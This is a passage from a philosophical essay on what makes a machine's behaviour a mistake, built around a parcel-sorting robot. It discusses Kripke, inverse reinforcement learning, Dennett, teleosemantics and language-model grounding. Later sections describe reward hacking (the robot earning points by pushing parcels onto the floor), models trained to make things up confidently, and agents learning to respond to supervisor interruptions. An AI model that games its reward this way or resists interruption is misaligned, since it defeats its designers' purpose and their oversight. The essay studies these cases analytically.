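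Other readers objected that one could open the machine. Logic gates are not ambiguous, one of them argued, so if we found a calculator on an alien planet we could work out whether it adds or quadds. This partly answers the problem. If the robot's circuits treat labels of 57 and above differently, the technician can discover this before a parcel with such a label arrives, but she will not discover whether it is a defect. A parcel counter with only eight binary digits can count to 255, and the next parcel takes it back to 0. The same circuit has a serious fault if the depot uses it for billing, but works well if it only has to mark the start of each new batch of 256 parcels.

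Defenders of the ordinary way of talking about computers have other replies. Stabler (1987) argued in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* that the usual account of physical computation can answer Kripke without becoming circular. Even if he is right, explaining what a machine does compute doesn't settle what it should compute, which was Tucker's distinction. David Lewis thought that addition is a better candidate than quaddition because it is more natural, meaning that adding is the same kind of thing each time, whereas quadding changes partway through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is not obvious how to apply naturalness to mathematical functions. Naturalness would also be an unreliable guide in the depot, where the owner may have wanted an overflow chute.

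In practice, we seldom have this difficulty with computers. Kripke's explanation was that people design them with definite intentions about which programs they should run. We can usually find out what those intentions were. Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, thinks the problem still threatens the definition of a computer as a physical machine that performs computations. The question of mistakes requires only the more limited conclusion that behaviour and circuitry can show that a machine departed from a given program, but not which program to judge it by.

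### Can self-correction reveal the rule?

Dispositionalists can reply that this leaves out how people treat their own answers. Besides first-order dispositions to give answers, people have second-order dispositions to keep those answers consistent and to revise the ones that don't fit. Suppose someone says that 19 + 19 is 28, checks her working, notices the missing carry and changes the answer to 38. Someone following a no-carry rule would check the sum and keep 28. So behaviour would reveal whether she had made a mistake or was following a different rule.

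A robot could have such dispositions too. Suppose it photographs each label again just before releasing the parcel, and pulls the parcel back if the second reading differs from the first. It reads a 7 as a 1, moves towards chute 1, takes the second photograph and turns to chute 7. The technician has some evidence that the move towards chute 1 was wrong by a standard that the robot itself applies. She has no such evidence about a robot that pushes parcels onto the floor and leaves them there.

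This reply works fairly well for occasional errors. But the check is also something the robot does, so it can go wrong too. If the second photograph is blurrier than the first, the robot may "correct" good readings into bad ones. The technician can see only one movement followed by another that reverses it. To call the second movement a correction, she has to assume that it brought the robot closer to what it should do. Kripke's sceptic could raise the same problem about a person who first says 5 and then changes her answer to 125, by claiming that she means quus and that the change was the error.

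The reply also has difficulty with errors that the check does not catch. If a smudge makes a 7 look like a 1 in both photographs, the robot will never pull the parcel back. Likewise, Smith may forget to carry when she checks her sum. A dispositionalist could appeal to what she would say in better conditions. Jared Warren's version, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, refers to normal situations, in which the person is clear-headed and the air contains no mind-bending chemicals. The encyclopedia's objection is that a sober person who meant quus but answered with the sum would be answering incorrectly. To rule this out, the description of normal situations would apparently have to specify that the person means addition, which is what the theory was meant to explain.

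Self-correction is good evidence of a mistake if we assume that the system's checks usually improve its answers, but watching the system doesn't establish that they do.

### One policy and many possible goals

A mathematical result about machine learning leads to a similar conclusion by another route. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer observes someone's behaviour and tries to infer what that person wants. Researchers usually assume that the person acts optimally, or optimally apart from some random noise. But human errors are often systematic, so a learner that wants to allow for them has two things to infer:

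- a **reward function** *R*, which represents what the agent wants
- a **planner** *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all of the agent's biases and blunders

A pair (*p*, *R*) of a planner and a reward function is compatible with the observed policy π if *p*(*R*) = π, meaning that the planner, given that reward function, produces exactly the observed behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, so limited observation is not a problem. Even then, the observer can't infer the reward function from the policy alone, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. One such planner produces the same policy whatever reward function it receives.

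The parcel robot in case 3 can push a parcel onto the floor, put it in the right chute or leave it alone. It pushes the parcel onto the floor. One explanation is that its reward function gives 1 point for the push and 0 for the other two actions, and a perfect planner picks the action with the highest score. Another is that the push scores −1 and the other actions score 0, but a perverse planner picks the action with the lowest score. A third is that every action scores 0 and the planner chooses the push regardless of the scores.

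These three explanations are strange, but they fit the behaviour exactly as well as the explanations in the last two rows of this table, which people would take seriously.

| What the robot wants | How it plans | The parcel on the floor is |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever it does | Perfectly | A success |
| The opposite of whatever it does | As badly as possible | A failure |
| Nothing | It pushes regardless | Neither |
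| Parcels off the table | Competently | A success |
| Parcels in the right chute | Badly, treating the floor as a chute | A failure |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor, doesn't pick out the right pair. They measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and their argument has three steps.

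1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can recover the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. The three strange pairs consist of the policy plus a few short instructions, such as "give 1 point for whatever the policy does, then pick the highest score". They are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be.
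3. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program only slightly longer. So a sensible explanation and its perverse twin are about equally simple.

These steps depend on using a programming language that can express such instructions briefly. One could invent a language in which the sensible pair had the shortest description, but that would assume the conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation of a human being is more complex than the strange ones, because it has to specify each bias in detail. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. For the robot, "it wants parcels off the table" is a short description, but a compatible pair must also specify enough detail to reproduce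 every movement of the arm, including the clumsy ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the observer needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what an agent is likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Since behaviour alone doesn't show whether someone is being irrational, people must share some of these assumptions.

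Looking inside the agent can provide further evidence. In another of their examples, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. If we could read her decision procedure, we could see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner. But we would have to know that the part labelled "cards" represented the cards, and the learned numbers in the sorting robot have no labels.

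The machine's history is also evidence. If the reward function had survived the fire, the technician would know that training gave the robot a point for every parcel that left the table, which would support the fourth row. But a different depot might have rewarded only parcels in the right chute, trained its robot badly and ended up with the same policy. The two robots would behave identically, so nobody could tell by watching them which one was good at what its training rewarded.

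### Is the purpose of a system what it does?

The British management consultant Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does avoids the problem. In a speech that nelhage (2025) quotes, Beer called this a "bald fact" and a better place to start than assumptions about people's good intentions. According to Wikipedia's *The purpose of a system is what it does*, Beer also said there is no point in attributing to a system a purpose it constantly fails to achieve. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, takes the maxim to mean that "the machine is never broken", so we should start by assuming that a system's results are what it was designed to produce.

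If we take the maxim literally, nothing can fail, because nothing can fall short of what it does. In terms of planners and rewards, taking it literally amounts to choosing the first row of the table for every system. That choice is also a normative assumption, even though Beer presented the maxim as plain fact.

The blogger Scott Alexander attacked the maxim in April 2025. In *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, Reddy repeats one of Alexander's examples, a hospital that cures two-thirds of its cancer patients. Taken literally, the maxim implies that the hospital's purpose is to cure two-thirds of them. By the same reasoning, the sorting robot's purpose on a typical day is to deliver 940 parcels correctly, misdirect 50 and drop 10. If a dirty lens reduces the 940 to 900 the next day, the maxim implies that the robot's purpose has changed,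 not that it has got worse at its job.

In a follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander argued that knowing a system's purpose helps us predict its behaviour even when it fails to achieve that purpose. Iranian intelligence has repeatedly failed to keep Israeli agents out of the country's nuclear programme. Someone who knows that its purpose is to keep them out will expect it to question security staff and try to intercept messages, but someone who refuses to attribute that purpose will have no idea what to expect. Alexander thinks it is clearer to say that the agency has this purpose and usually fails.

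Reddy defends the maxim as an often useful heuristic. Some of Alexander's commenters defended it as an answer to managers who know a system's results, keep it going for years, and excuse those results by restating its official purpose. Alexander accepts a weaker version, that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, we should consider whether it is succeeding at another purpose. He also agrees that inferring purposes from behaviour can make sense when nobody designed the system.

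Alexander is right about the robot that delivers 940 parcels correctly, but his own test supports Beer on the robot that pushes parcels onto the floor. If we assume this robot is trying to use the right chutes, we will expect it to turn towards them and perhaps retrieve parcels that fall, but it does neither. The description "It gets parcels off the table" is a much better guide to what it will do next. The owner can still complain that the robot fails to do what he bought it for, but that complaint concerns his purpose.

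Prediction also rules out the first explanation in the table, because the technician can't use "it wants whatever it does" to predict what the robot will do with a parcel she hasn't seen yet. But prediction can't rule out the perverse twins. A robot that wants parcels to stay on the table and plans as badly as possible will push off exactly the same parcels as one that wants them off and plans well. To reject the bad-planning explanation, we have to assume that agents tend to act in ways that serve their goals.

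### Dennett's three stances

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett made that assumption the basis of a theory. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its material make-up and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we expect it to do what it was built to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing how it works inside. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. People usually play against a chess computer this way, ignoring its program and assuming that it wants to win and will find the good moves. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in detail from the intentional stance has beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense.

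Predictions from the intentional stance fail when the system is not rational enough, and Dennett thought we then have to explain what happened from one of the other stances. In one of his examples, a boy selling lemonade at 12 cents a glass takes a quarter and gives back 11 cents instead of 13. It is hard to say exactly what the boy believed about the sum, because any false belief we attribute to him will conflict with other things he knows about numbers and coins. A better explanation, at the level of design, would describe how he does arithmetic and where the process went wrong. We would still call it a mistake, partly because we expect him to be surprised and hand over another two cents when someone points it out.

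The robot's failures call for different stances. When the motor jams (case 1), we can describe the robot as wanting to put the parcel in chute 12, but that leads us to expect a complete movement, and only the physical stance explains why the arm stopped. When the robot misreads a 7 (case 2), the intentional stance explains its choice of chute. It takes the label to show a 1, so chute 1 is the sensible choice. To explain the misreading, we look at the robot's design and the photographs it learned from. The intentional stance is enough to explain the robot that pushes parcels onto the floor, as long as we say that it wants parcels off the table.

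Unlike Beer's maxim, Dennett's approach allows for failures, and it lets the technician identify them without the owner's records. She looks for the goal that best predicts the robot's behaviour and treats the exceptions as possible mistakes. But she has to decide what counts as the best prediction. "It wants parcels off the table" is true of all 1,000 parcels on a typical day, but doesn't predict where any of them will go. "It wants each parcel in the chute on its label" predicts the exact chute and is right 940 times. If she prefers the more informative description, she has to accept 60 exceptions, which gives her a reason to call them failures.

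The parcels with the smudged label (case 5) are harder, because she could predict where they go by adding an exception to the robot's goal. The goal would then be to put each parcel in the chute on its label, except for parcels with this smudge, which go in chute 1. This improves her predictions and turns every one of those failures into a success. To count them as mistakes, she has to leave the exception out of the goal and explain it by how the label reader works, as Dennett did with the boy's arithmetic.

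## Can a mistake be the machine's own?

The technician at the abandoned depot has to choose how to describe the robot's goal, so the standard for its mistakes still comes partly from her. Some scientists and philosophers have looked within the machine for a standard that doesn't depend on her, in the feedback that steers it or the learning that shaped it. Others think a machine would also have to notice its own errors, or have something to lose by making them.

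### Steering by an error signal

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* that some machines have purposes of their own. They examined objects from the outside, comparing their inputs with their outputs. They called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to something else. They held that a clock serves its owner's purpose but is not purposeful in this sense, because its movement is not directed towards any final condition. But they called some machines, such as a torpedo that seeks its target, intrinsically purposeful.

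The torpedo works by negative feedback. It uses signals from the target to detect how far off course it is, which Rosenblueth and colleagues called the "margin of error", and steers to reduce that gap. A snake striking at a frog probably has no such guidance, because the strike is over before a nerve signal could correct it. Feedback can also increase the error. A machine following a moving light may overshoot, receive a stronger signal to turn back, overshoot further on the other side, and swing ever more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with patients who have damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills.

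The sorting robot also steers by feedback if its camera tracks the gap between the parcel and the chute. When the arm is 40 centimetres from chute 12, the error signal is 40 centimetres. This error exists whatever the owner thinks, but it isn't a mistake, because the arm is still moving towards the chute as it should. When the robot misreads a 7 as a 1 (case 2), the arm steers perfectly to chute 1, and the error signal falls to zero as the parcel reaches the wrong chute. So feedback can reveal a clumsy movement towards a goal, but not that the robot picked the goal by misreading a label.

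The American philosopher Richard Taylor objected in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that we can't pick out an inanimate object's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes. If a clock happens to break down at midnight on 1 January, it has reached a final condition with a definite relation to the new year, so stopping then was its purpose by the broad definition. By the same reasoning, a motor that jams when the robot's arm is 30 centimetres above the table (case 1) has brought the arm to its goal.

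The narrower definition, which requires feedback, excludes the clock because no signal from midnight guided it. But Taylor also objected that a goal can be absent. Suppose the robot searches its table for a parcel that a worker has already taken away. The missing parcel can't send signals, yet the search seems to have an aim. The obvious explanation is that something inside the robot represents the parcel, but the 1943 paper had deliberately ignored what was inside the object.

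In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener responded to Taylor's objections to their work with the example of a car following a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis if mechanical sensors and controls guided the car instead of a driver. It makes little difference to a prediction of where the car will turn. But if the car hits the wrong man, the driver mistook him for somebody else, while it is not clear that the sensors took him for anybody. Taylor held that purposeful behaviour requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, though he allowed that both may be unconscious.

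Even a thermostat raises this difficulty. The device responds to the bending of a metal strip, so setting its dial to 20 degrees does not by itself settle whether its goal is a warm room or a certain bend in the strip. If a lamp warms the strip to 20 degrees while the room is at 15, the thermostat has reached the second goal but not the first, and the feedback loop works in the same way on either description. To say that the thermostat is wrong about the room, we need a reason to think that the strip represents the room.

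### How can an inner state be false?

Suppose the robot enters an inner state, ONE, whenever it is about to use chute 1. On a simple theory, a state means whatever causes it. Both 1s and 7s with a short top stroke cause ONE, so on this theory ONE means "a 1, or a 7 with a short top stroke", and the robot was right.

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the meaning turns into a list joined by "or". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates it with a person who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. If the paper caused the thought "cat", then on the simple theory "cat" means "cat or crumpled paper", so the thought was true. The theory makes error impossible, because anything that causes the thought becomes part of its meaning.

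Many philosophers answer that an inner state has a function, which it can fail to perform. A pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even if it is too diseased to secrete any. On the most popular account, the function comes from history. Pineal glands exist today because secreting melatonin helped the ancestors of the animals that have them. Similarly, ONE could have the function of indicating 1s, and it would then be false when a 7 set it off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that defenders of these theories regard such norms as descriptive. A gland's having a function implies nothing about what anybody ought to do. These theories therefore explain falsehood without appealing to a user, but they don't explain blame.

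The American philosopher Fred Dretske tested the idea on marine bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which in their waters also leads down to sediment without oxygen. If we hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This looks like the example Dretske wanted of "nature's way of making a mistake", but whether it is one depends on the function of the magnets. If their function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, the bacteria have misrepresented their surroundings, but if it is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north, they have represented it correctly. The magnets helped the bacteria's ancestors survive by indicating both at once, so evolutionary history does not settle which of the two is their function.

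Dretske's solution in 1986 was to require learning. An animal that can keep learning new signs of the same thing is not tied to any fixed list of signs, so it makes sense to say its inner state is about the thing itself. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, and the list of signs is then complete. The requirement also seems to exclude errors by senses an animal is born with. Dretske later dropped learning as a condition for meaning in general, but kept it for the kind of meaning that can explain behaviour.

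Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, looked instead at whatever uses the representation, which she called its consumer. A beaver slaps the water with its tail and other beavers dive. The signal and the response have lasted because diving helped beavers when danger was nearby. The slap therefore means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms. A slap is true only if there is danger, whatever set it off.

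### What does training select for?

For Dretske and Millikan, then, a mistake could belong to the machine itself if training gives its inner states functions. Processes other than biological evolution can create functions. Dretske appealed to conditioning, and the philosopher Justin Garson argued that a function can arise when some things last while others disappear.

The training of the label reader seems to fit. The training program compared each answer with the number attached to the photograph and adjusted the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of the discrepancy between the two. The states that remain are there because they correlated with the right digits. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats this process as artificial selection, in which a set of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss. It also notes that mutations are random, whereas training changes the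 weights in the direction of lower loss. This difference probably doesn't matter much, since animals don't learn by random mutation either.

Dretske's theory has to be loosened to fit a label reader, though. On his strict definition, a state indicates 1s only if there is always a 1 when the state occurs. A label reader makes errors throughout its training, and the program uses these errors to improve it. We would have to say that the reader acquired the function of indicating 1s by indicating them more and more reliably.

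A more serious objection is that people chose the photographs and the scoring rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if functions are to explain how meaning arises, they can't depend on anyone's intentions, because intentions already have meaning. One could therefore argue that the label reader, like a clock, has only its engineers' standard and none of its own. But the engineers did not choose which inner states would come to perform the task, and training can produce a standard that nobody wanted. When the robot pushes parcels onto the floor (case 3), it is doing what its points reinforced. If training confers functions, the robot is performing its function well, by a standard that came from people's choices but that they didn't intend.

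The last section's two robots also differ in their history. They behave identically but were rewarded for different things in training. When a parcel lands on the floor, the robot rewarded only for correct deliveries has failed by the standard of its training, while the robot rewarded for getting any parcel off the table has succeeded.

Dretske's and Millikan's approaches can disagree about whether the misread 7 is an error. The label reader learned from photographs with correct numbers, so on Dretske's approach ONE plausibly has the function of indicating 1s, which would make the misread 7 an error. On Millikan's approach, the answer depends on the consumer of the label, which is the part of the policy that moves the arm. If this part learned by copying recordings of human sorters, correct readings helped it to copy them, and the misread 7 is an error. But if it learned only from points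 for parcels that left the table, correct readings never helped it, and there is no good reason to say that ONE means a 1 for this part of the policy.

Functions may also fail to solve Fodor's problem. Shapiro's *Darwin and Disjunction* quotes him as saying that "piling on the teleology just doesn't help". If the customer who uses brown tape for chute 7 did so throughout training, training could have selected the robot's state for indicating 7s or for indicating brown tape. When the customer buys white tape and the robot goes wrong, the first description makes this an error, but the second makes it a correct report that there is no brown tape. The bacteria raise the same problem. In practice, engineers can reduce it by training with many kinds of tape, which is roughly what Dretske's learning requirement calls for.

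### What could a language model be wrong about?

The same argument runs through much of the recent philosophy of large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce more text. In pre-training, the first stage of their training, they learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that the training program compares the prediction only with the token that came next in the text. Pre-training therefore doesn't penalize a false prediction that matches the text. If a web page in the training data gives the wrong year for a battle, pre-training makes the model more likely to give that year.

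So a model fresh from pre-training has a standard to meet, but that standard seems to concern text. By that standard, the model succeeds when it produces a false sentence that people often write. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) likewise expresses doubt that one can find in pre-training a function involving the world beyond the text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think that later training can select for a relation between a model's states and the facts. They give particular weight to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. If people prefer true answers because they are true, this training selects for that relation. They do not claim that such a model understands anything or has any conception of truth. They also deny that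 it needs a camera or a body, so a robot that handles parcels would not automatically have an advantage over a chatbot.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that if a state has the function of representing one thing, activating it for another counts as an error. It also describes a less demanding view, on which a system can make errors as long as other people can assess it. That view makes errors easy to find, but it doesn't require the machine to have a standard of its own.

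The case for human feedback depends on what the raters reward. If they can't check the facts and prefer confident answers, training selects for confidence. In that case, a model that confidently makes up a book title has done what its training rewarded, much like the robot that pushes parcels onto the floor. Fine-tuning therefore gives a model a standard of truth only to the extent that it penalises false answers.

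### Errors that the machine can detect

Mark Bickhard, an American psychologist and philosopher, has argued since the 1990s that a function based on history is the wrong kind of standard. If a lion came into existence by accident, identical molecule for molecule to a lion in a zoo, its heart would pump blood just as well. But according to the historical theory, its heart would have no function, because it would have no history of selection. Bickhard concludes that functions of this kind make no difference to what an animal does. If ONE is false only because of how training went years ago, the robot cannot use that fact.

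Animals learn from their errors, so they must be able to detect some of them. Bickhard therefore requires that the system itself be able to detect its errors at least sometimes, though not infallibly. He explains how this is possible by treating representation as anticipation. An animal's state indicates what it could do next and what would happen if it did. If it acts and something else happens, the anticipation was false, and the animal can respond to the error without an observer to compare its state with the world.

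We could give the robot something similar by putting a barcode scanner in each chute. The robot drops a parcel into chute 1 and anticipates a signal that the parcel belongs there. The scanner signals a mismatch, and the robot takes the parcel back and tries another chute. This is a better check than the second photograph in the last section, because the same smudge can make the robot misread both photographs.

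Bickhard also asks why a mismatch should count as a failure and not just as another event. He finds the answer in systems that keep themselves going. A candle flame does this in a simple way, since its heat melts and vaporises more wax and draws in fresh air. A bacterium that feeds on sugar keeps swimming while the sugar gets more concentrated, and otherwise tumbles and heads in a new direction. If it gets this wrong for long enough, it dies. The robot goes on existing whichever chute it uses, as long as somebody pays for the electricity. On Bickhard's account, failing to find its charger would be a better candidate for a mistake of the robot's own than missorting a parcel.

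Chacón Sartori (2025), in *Architectures of Error*, draws a similar distinction between programmers and the language models that write code. Programmers write faulty code because they get tired, forget things or misunderstand the task, whereas a model does so because it reproduces statistical patterns. If a script replaced the C++ output command "cout" with Python's "print" in the training data, the model would consistently write faulty C++. Chacón Sartori considers self-correction the main difference. A person who notices a mistake can think again, but a model lacks awareness and can't recognise a failure unless a human has defined what counts as one. If its instructions said that every coding error was a good result, it would check its own work by that standard.

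The example shows that people can replace a model's standard with an instruction, but not that the model can't detect failures by the standard it has. Chacón Sartori himself cites work on coding agents, which are language models that act through tools. These agents correct some of their code by checking one another's results, although they often persist in the wrong direction after an early mistake. Human programmers also rely on tests that somebody else wrote. How often agents notice their errors is an empirical question.

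Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, gives a more useful account of what self-correction requires, and it comes close to the first half of Bickhard's demand. He argues that a model whose states are about the world may still be unable to detect and repair a new error. A model trained on text inherits many corrections that people made before publishing the text. But if a shop changes its opening hours after training ends, a model that answers from its weights alone has no access to the new hours. It would need a current source, such as the shop's web page.

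Reynolds uses the term "corrective control" for the ability to find and repair such discrepancies. It requires that evidence reach the system, that the check be independent enough of the original answer, that the system trace the discrepancy to its source, and that the revision improve the answer. The robot's second photograph doesn't qualify because it isn't independent enough of the original answer. A model that writes a function, runs it, reads the error message and fixes the code can meet these conditions, but one that produces the function in one go can't, even if its code happens to work.

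Corrective control belongs to what Reynolds calls an arrangement, meaning the model together with the tools, records and people that can affect its output on a given task. If a human reviewer finds the error, the arrangement had corrective control even though the model did not catch it. Anyone who says the mistake was the machine's own therefore has to decide what counts as part of the machine. Reynolds also notes that an arrangement need not be a thinking subject.

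### Having something at stake

The philosopher John Haugeland thought that the trouble with computers is that they "don't give a damn". In his 1998 essay *Truth and Rule-Following*, he explained why biological functions can't substitute for caring. Suppose a species of bird has evolved to avoid yellow butterflies because most of them are poisonous. A healthy bird, in good light, rejects a rare yellow butterfly that is harmless. Haugeland saw no reason to say that the bird mistook it for a poisonous one, since the bird detected yellow and responded as birds of its kind do. On this view, something that works properly in normal conditions can't be mistaken merely by the standard of its function. The same would apply to a label reader that misreads an unusual 7.

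Haugeland thought that being right or wrong about objects requires a commitment to standards. A chess player who sees a bishop on a square it could not legally have reached looks again, asks whether somebody knocked the board, and refuses to continue until the position makes sense. Scientists with two measurements that can't both be correct check their instruments, repeat the experiment and revise their theories, and if nothing helps, they may have to abandon the whole approach. The player and the scientists can be mistaken because they won't tolerate results that their standards rule out.

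The robot could follow a similar routine. If one photograph shows a 1 and the next shows a 7, the robot could take a third, clean its lens, and stop work if the readings still conflict. Haugeland would presumably say that the engineers had insisted on consistent readings and that the robot was only carrying out their policy. Relatedly, Chacón Sartori observes that people who change their idea of success feel the effects on their own well-being, and he asks what affects an AI model.

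When a model fails in training, it loses reward, and this changes its weights. We would need a further argument to show that this matters to the model. A model whose weights are frozen doesn't even lose reward when it fails.

Haugeland's condition seems too demanding if it applies to each task separately. A bored human sorter who doesn't care where the parcels go can still put one in the wrong chute by mistake. Haugeland could reply that she cares about other things and is able to adopt the standards of the job, even if she doesn't care about them today. This is plausible, but the condition then concerns what kind of being she is and explains very little about what happened to the parcel.

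### From the thermostat to the coding agent

None of these writers judged all of the machines below, so the table applies their conditions to each machine. The second column uses the 1943 account, the third uses Dretske and Millikan's approach, and the last two treat error detection and whether anything is at stake as separate questions.

| Machine | Steers by feedback from a goal | Has functions from learning or selection | Detects its own errors | Has something at stake |
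|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No, its makers chose its function | No, a warm lamp fools it | No |
| Label reader with frozen weights | No | Probably | No | No |
| Sorting robot with scanners in the chutes | Yes | Probably | Yes, for wrong chutes | No |
| Language model answering from its weights | No | Disputed, with a better case after fine-tuning | Sometimes, if its answer contradicts itself | No clear sign |
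| Coding agent that runs tests | Yes | Same as the language model | Yes, for errors the tests reveal | No clear sign |

The thermostat has a goal in the 1943 sense but can't be wrong about the temperature in any sense that Bickhard would accept. The label reader doesn't steer towards anything but can plausibly give a false answer. The coding agent meets most of the conditions. When it writes a faulty function, runs a test, and changes the line that caused the failure, it has fallen short of a standard that it was using at the time. This was the agent's own mistake if detecting the error is enough, but not on Haugeland's account or Bickhard's full account, because the agent had nothing at stake in the result.

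### Does the machine's own standard explain anything?

A sceptic can reply that talk of the machine's own norms is useless for prediction and repair. An engineer who wants the robot to stop misreading 7s will collect more photographs of 7s with short top strokes, retrain the label reader and test it. She will do the same whether the error was the robot's own or only a failure to meet the owner's purpose.

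The two robots with the same policy support the sceptic. On the historical theory, one of them is failing and the other succeeding, but this makes no difference to what either will do tomorrow. History helps predict their behaviour if both continue to learn, since the one that earns points for any parcel off the table will probably push more of them onto the floor. But the engineer needs to know the reward function to predict this, and she doesn't need to add that it has given the robot a norm.

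The ability to detect errors is different because it changes what the robot does next. A robot with scanners in the chutes retrieves the parcel and a robot without them does not, and installing a scanner may be cheaper than collecting another thousand photographs. Reynolds tests his account by whether it is useful in this way. If he is right, access to records should help a language model most where it lacks records, and checking its answers against one another should help most where they are inconsistent. If every addition helped equally with every task, that would count against his account. He also requires his distinctions to predict new cases better than a simpler model based only on what information the system has.

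The sceptic can accept all of this, because "detects a mismatch and takes the parcel back" is an ordinary engineering description that doesn't specify whose standard the robot used. So the sceptic is right that the word "own" adds little for the engineer. But when we ask whose mistake something was, we usually also want to know who should answer for it. A human sorter who says "my mistake" accepts that she should have done better and may owe somebody an apology. The robot can retrieve the parcel without accepting either, and its ability to detect the error is no reason to direct the complaint at the robot instead of the depot.

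## If the stated objective is wrong, whose mistake is the result?

The depot seems to deserve the complaint most clearly in case 3, where the robot pushes parcels onto the floor. The robot earned the points its engineers had offered, without malfunctioning or misreading a label. If anyone made a mistake, it was apparently whoever chose the scoring rule.

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had helped write the 1943 paper on purposeful machines, later warned about such cases. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) considered machines that, once started, act too fast for people to step in. He argued that before starting such a machine, people should check that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire", rather than something that only resembles it.

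One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The unsaleable bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Another example is a machine that learns when to launch missiles. It would have to learn from a war game, because enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points by sacrificing national survival. Wiener compared these cases to stories about magic that grants wishes literally, such as "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

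Wiener blamed such results on incomplete communication between two agencies that are "essentially foreign to each other". He also rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Draughts programs that learned from their games could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, using tactics the programmers might not have foreseen. So the designer supplies the purpose but may not know what method the machine will find. In this respect the pushing robot differs from the billing program, where the programmer typed the wrong sign. Wiener still directed his warning at people, because they were the ones who could check that the machine's purpose matched what they wanted.

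### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

In 2018 the AI researchers Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini distinguished three kinds of specification. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) explains them using the example of a robot that has to move a mug.

- The **ideal specification** is a hypothetical description of the objective that fully matches what the designers want. The robot should move the mug from one place to another within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else.
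- The **design specification** is what the designers actually build into the system. For the mug, this could be a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and takes points away if it is slow or puts the mug in the wrong place.
- The **revealed specification** is what people see the system do once it is at work.

For the sorting robot, the ideal specification is that each parcel goes down the right chute. The design specification gives a point for each parcel that leaves the table. In case 3, the revealed specification is roughly "clear the table by the quickest route".

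*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) defines misspecification as a mistake the designer makes in implementing the task specification, which leaves a gap between the ideal specification and the design specification. A wrong objective is then always the designer's mistake by definition, just as only people can make mistakes under the old IEEE convention. The definition does not show that the designer could have done better.

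Amazon's tool for screening job applicants fits the definition well. According to Rudner and Toner, Amazon trained the tool on the CVs of people it had hired in the past, and it then rated applicants from one to five stars. After several months, engineers discovered that it gave lower ratings to CVs with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". They wanted it to find strong candidates, but they had trained it to find candidates who resembled earlier recruits, most of whom were presumably men. The tool may have been good at finding such candidates, but it was bad at identifying strong ones. Someone should have noticed the difference, so "mistake" seems a fair word for what the designers did.

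Kenton and colleagues use "specification" broadly, to include the training environment and the learning algorithm. A designer can therefore misspecify a task even with a perfect reward function. Suppose a supervisor sometimes stops the sorting robot's arm, and the engineers want the robot to learn as if these interruptions never happened. Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, learns a policy that ignores interruptions, but a similar algorithm called SARSA does not, so engineers who choose SARSA by accident have misspecified the task.

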